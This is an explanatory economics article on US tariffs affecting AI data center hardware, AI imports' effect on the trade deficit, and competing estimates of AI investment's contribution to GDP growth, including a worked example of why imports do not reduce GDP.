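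USTR has made no finding yet on Mexico, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Mexico is one of the largest sources of US server imports and one of two economies still under investigation.

### The dispute over the data center carve-out

The chip tariff is the bigger threat to tariff-free servers. The January proclamation provided for a review of the data center exemption, and the Commerce Department's report was due on 1 July. It had not appeared by late August, when news outlets reported that the administration was preparing a wider tariff that could include servers, laptops and game consoles. *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the data center exemption might end. According to 정 (2026), in *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*, White House spokesman Kush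 Desai said that bringing chip manufacturing back was a top priority for the president.

The plan closely resembles the one Politano thought most likely eleven months earlier. Lutnick said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would not pay and that the plan was modeled on the treatment of pharmaceuticals, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Taiwan has already negotiated terms. Its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in 三立新聞網's *美國又要課半導體關稅 龔明鑫說話了！* that Taiwanese companies investing in the United States could import goods worth 2.5 times their investment duty-free. With such allowances, the largest server makers might pay little even if the data center exemption ended, as Politano expected.

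CCIA wants to keep the exemption and extend it to data centers below 100 megawatts, which do not currently qualify. It notes that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose about three and a half times. CCIA concludes that servers are getting more expensive and that a tariff would add to the price. But a rack of AI chips does far more computing than an ordinary server from 2019, so much of the increase probably reflects better machines rather than higher prices for the same ones. CCIA is more persuasive when it says that tariffs meant to counter excess capacity make little sense for equipment in short supply.

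As of early December 2026, companies can still import most data center computers without paying the new tariffs:

| Tariff | Status | Data center computers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on advanced chips (Section 232) | In force since January 2026 | Exempt for data centers above 100 megawatts |
| 10% or 12.5% over forced labor (Section 301) | In force since July 2026 | Earlier exemptions largely kept |
| 15% on Taiwan over excess capacity (Section 301) | Proposed; hearings start 25 January 2027 | Servers, parts and chips excluded in the draft |
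| Wider chip tariff (Section 232) | Under discussion | Servers may be included |

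## The trade deficit and GDP

### What AI adds to the trade deficit

The trade deficit is the amount by which a country's imports exceed its exports. Trump promised that tariffs would shrink it, but the American goods deficit reached a record in 2025, according to Axios. Waugh estimates that it would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the AI boom.

Waugh compares the actual 2025 deficit with a hypothetical one in which trade in AI-related goods had grown only as fast as trade in other goods since 2023. Osmonbekov puts the difference at $194 billion, or 16% of the deficit, which implies a total deficit of about $1.2 trillion. The calculation covers exports as well as imports. Horwich reports that American exports of AI-related goods rose 35% over the two years, and Waugh believes that some of them crossed the Mexican border several times as parts of the same supply chain. The extra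 exports offset part of the much larger rise in imports.

Waugh calls this a "simple accounting exercise". He changes only the trade in AI goods and leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so his figure isn't an estimate of what the deficit would actually have been.

The total deficit has not moved in step with AI imports. In the first nine months of 2026, the deficit in goods and services was $92.4 billion (12.2%) smaller than a year earlier, even though computer imports kept growing. That fall overstates the improvement, because companies had rushed goods into the country in early 2025 to beat the tariffs. Raw Story's *Trade deficit blows past forecasts in fresh blow to Trump's signature pitch* (2026) reports that the goods deficit then widened for four months in a row and reached $149.5 billion in October, the highest since March 2025. Goods imports jumped by $21.1 billion to a record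 that month, but the deficit rose by only $14.4 billion because exports rose too.

A country's trade deficit equals its total spending minus the value of what it produces. Another $1 million of imported servers therefore widens the deficit by $1 million only if everything else stays the same. If the buyer cancels a $1 million order for German machine tools to pay for the servers, the deficit doesn't change. Heavy spending on data centers can have a similar effect across the whole economy by pushing up interest rates, which leads other companies to invest less.

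Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, finds roughly this pattern in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The part of the deficit due to AI surged while the rest shrank, leaving the total roughly unchanged.

Without AI imports, though, the trade deficit would have fallen. Osmonbekov reports that in Furman's simulation of a 2026 without the AI boom, the deficit drops to its smallest share of GDP since 1998. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) also links technologies that rapidly make equipment cheaper and more powerful to a lasting deterioration in the current account, which is the trade balance plus international income and transfers.

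### Why imports do not reduce GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. The first three include everything that American households, companies and governments buy, wherever it was made. Subtracting imports removes the foreign-made part, leaving what the United States produced.

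Suppose an American company pays $100 for a server. Of that, $90 pays for foreign hardware and $10 pays for American work, such as transport and installation. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $90, so GDP rises by

$100 − $90 = $10.

Subtracting imports only cancels the $90 of foreign production that statisticians had already counted as investment. If the company had never bought the server, both entries would disappear and GDP would be $10 lower. The proportions are realistic, since Furman assumes that imports make up close to 90% of spending on computers for data centers and 80% on communications equipment, but only about 10% on construction.

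When companies import fewer servers, the investment line in GDP falls along with the import line. The minus sign on imports therefore doesn't mean that imports reduce GDP, though people often read it that way. Official releases can add to the confusion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) notes that "imports are a subtraction in the calculation of GDP" and that a fall in imports therefore makes a positive contribution, which is correct for the import line on its own.

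A July 2026 headline from Yardeni QuickTakes, *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales*, makes the usual mistake. At the time, the Atlanta Fed estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4%, with net exports subtracting 1.3 percentage points. If the computers had stayed in Taiwan, investment or inventories would have been lower by almost as much as imports, so growth would not have been 2.7%.

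Imports can reduce American production when buyers choose a foreign product over an American one. The minus sign before imports in the GDP formula doesn't measure this lost production. For AI servers, the loss is probably small in the short run, because American factories could not have filled most of the orders.

Monthly trade figures also don't translate directly into GDP, partly because the national accounts leave out most gold that people buy as an investment. Meagan Schoenberger, an economist at KPMG, noted that gold made the October 2025 deficit look narrower than trade in other products implied.

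### Politano's three measures

A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that it accounts for. Roughly,

contribution ≈ share of GDP × annualized growth rate.

If computer investment is 1% of GDP and grows at an annualized rate of 40%, it contributes 0.4 points to GDP growth. If it then stays at that record level, it contributes nothing. Likewise, imports subtract from growth only while they are rising.

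Politano has published three figures of this kind:

- **Investment before imports.** In October 2025 he reported in Apricitas that computer and software investment had contributed 0.71 points of the 3.8% growth in the second quarter. This corresponds to the $100 in the server example.
- **Investment net of imports.** In February 2026 he put AI investment, after subtracting imports, at 0.3 points of the 4.4% growth in the third quarter. This corresponds to the $10.
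- **Industry output.** In the same February post, he reported that the output of the computing infrastructure industry had contributed 0.57 points of that 4.4%.

The output figure comes from a different way of calculating GDP, which adds up the value each industry creates, meaning its sales minus the goods and services it uses up. Computing infrastructure companies rent out computing power and storage, so their output reflects the use of machines they already have, while both investment figures reflect purchases of new ones. The output figure also includes web hosting and other work unrelated to AI. Adding the 0.57 to the 0.3 would be a mistake, because they come from two ways of counting the same GDP.

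Politano's figure of 0.57 is surprisingly large. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that the entire information sector, which includes computing infrastructure, contributed 0.56 points that quarter. If Politano's figure is on the same basis, the sector's other industries, such as telecommunications and film, must have added nothing in total. Estimates for broader groups of industries are much larger. The San Francisco Fed's *Prospects for AI-related Activity Add to Uncertainty Around the Economic Outlook* (2026) attributes half of the quarter's growth to knowledge-intensive industries where AI job postings have surged, but those industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

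Politano's emphasis changed between the two posts. In October he described growth as "increasingly driven by today's AI buildout" and thought even 0.71 was too low. In February he wrote in Apricitas that the economy was "buoyed by the AI boom" but "nowhere near entirely driven by it". The October post explained how heavily the boom depended on imported machines but did not subtract them from the growth figure. The February post did, which makes it the better guide to American production. Imports don't explain the whole drop from 0.71 to 0.3, though, since the figures cover different quarters and the later one probably includes data center construction.

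### How missing parts distort the net figure

The investment in computer parts that Politano thinks official statistics miss matters more after subtracting imports than before.

Suppose a company imports $90 of parts and spends $10 on assembling them into a server in Texas. Investment should rise by $100. If statisticians treat some of the parts as ordinary business supplies and record only $50 of investment, but customs still records all $90 of imports, the calculation gives

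$50 − $90 = −$40

instead of the correct $10. The same $50 error halves the investment figure and turns the net figure negative. Politano's 0.3 could therefore be much too low, and official GDP growth would be too low as well. He doesn't estimate how much investment is missing, however, and the bias would be small if his import figure left out the same parts.

Subtracting computer imports can also leave out American work done earlier in the supply chain. Part of the $90 pays Nvidia for designing the chip. Some of that income may enter American GDP as exports in a category unrelated to computers, depending on how Nvidia arranges its sales. An estimate that subtracts the server but ignores those exports understates how much the United States earns from the boom.

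### The Federal Reserve study

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) offers the closest comparison with Politano's net figure. The three Federal Reserve Board economists add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract the contribution of net imports of computers, peripherals and parts.

AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. Its contribution was about 1.18 points before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. In the previous quarter, AI spending contributed 0.14 points, or 0.75 before subtracting 0.61 for net imports.

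Timing may explain part of that swing. A server that arrives in December and goes into a data center in February counts as an import in one quarter and as fixed investment in the next. The full national accounts record it as inventory in between, but Soto and colleagues exclude inventories. The average of the two quarters, about 0.44 points, is probably more informative than either one and is not far from Politano's 0.3.

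Their import adjustment is also rough. Some imported computers go to households, where they count as consumption, so Soto and colleagues reduce the weight of computer imports by multiplying it by

capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports).

They calculate this ratio from imports of all kinds. If capital goods made up 60% of the combined total, they would give computer imports only 60% of their usual weight. But data center servers are almost entirely capital goods, so this probably subtracts too little and makes AI's net contribution look too large. Any missing investment in parts would make it look too small. A lot of spending on power facilities and software is also unrelated to AI.

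### Why some estimates are much larger

The most widely repeated figure is that AI investment accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. It comes from Furman's X post of 27 September 2025. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth, and that the rest of the economy grew at an annualized rate of 0.1%.

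Furman's categories include office laptops and accounting software, and he did not subtract imports. He divided by GDP growth, which does exclude foreign production, so the percentage can far exceed 100%. If buying the $100 server were the only change in the economy, investment would account for 1,000% of growth. Growth was also slow in the first half of 2025, which makes any contribution's share look larger.

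Furman expected that without AI, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up about half of the lost growth. In the Richmond Fed article *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) repeats the 92% as the share of growth due to AI investments and mentions neither imports nor Furman's caveat.

The St. Louis Fed's estimate, from Patro and Rubinton's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026), covers the first nine months of 2025. It includes information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. Signal Briefing, an unsigned summary of such estimates, gives the result as 0.97 points, with individual quarters ranging from 0.48 to 1.30, again without subtracting imports.

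| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, reporting Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Apricitas, October 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | No | 19% |
| Apricitas, February 2026 | Third quarter of 2025 | Yes | 7% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | No | 56% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |

The shares vary so much from quarter to quarter that they are a poor way to compare estimates. Using annual growth smooths out some of this variation but doesn't correct for imports. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts technology investment at 44% to 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, depending on which categories are included, before subtracting imports.

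In a November 2026 simulation, Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much data center investment above its earlier trend had raised GDP, rather than its share of growth. By the third quarter of 2026, that extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP, of which about 1 percentage point was imported equipment. In the simulation, it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the accompanying rise in the stock market. The 0.3% is the total gain since mid-2024, so it isn't directly comparable to Politano's 0.3 points, which is an annualized contribution in a single quarter.

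Furman's result depends on the model and on his assumption that imports make up 75% of the spending. He thinks the true share could be higher, which would make the effect even smaller. S&P Global had previously estimated that GDP was about 0.5% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending had followed its earlier trend, but its estimate also included software, research and power construction.

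### The same sales in Taiwan's accounts

When a Taiwanese company sells hardware to an American data center, the export adds to Taiwan's GDP. It adds less than the full price because manufacturers there import some of their components and machinery.

Politano attributes the vast majority of Taiwan's recent boom to net exports. Taiwan's economy grew more than 12% in 2025, leaving it almost 23% larger than when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Manufacturing now makes up nearly 40% of the economy, the highest share since the late 1980s. As of March 2026, Taiwan's statistics agency expected growth of close to 8% for the year. American data centers don't explain all of the boom, since Chinese and other buyers contributed too. The effect is easier to see in Taiwan than in the United States because the American economy is more than thirty times as large.

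Politano describes a two-track economy in Taiwan, where chip workers prosper while the rest of the island makes little progress, and a cheap currency makes imported food and energy harder to afford. He expects a reversal to hit Taiwan especially hard, since it would suffer most of the lost production if American companies stopped buying. For the United States, Furman estimates that an end to the data center boom, together with the loss of AI stock gains, would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second.

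### What the machines produce later

The GDP recorded when a server is bought doesn't include what the server produces afterward. Suppose the owner of the $100 server rents it out for $40 a year and spends $10 a year on electricity and other supplies. The owner's business then adds $30 a year to American GDP, even though most of the server came from abroad. Over four years it adds $120, compared with the $10 recorded at purchase. But GDP doesn't deduct the wear on the server, so the owner's actual gain is much smaller, and replacing the server means importing another.

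In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate that services from new AI data centers could soon contribute to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment so far. They assume that companies keep using the machines as heavily, and charging as much for them, as they do now. Politano's figure for computing infrastructure already includes some of this output.

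It captures much less of the benefit to AI's customers. If an insurer uses AI to process more claims with the same staff, the gain appears in the insurance industry. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on productivity across the economy still appears small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has earlier causes. But they expect large and lasting effects as companies learn to use the technology.
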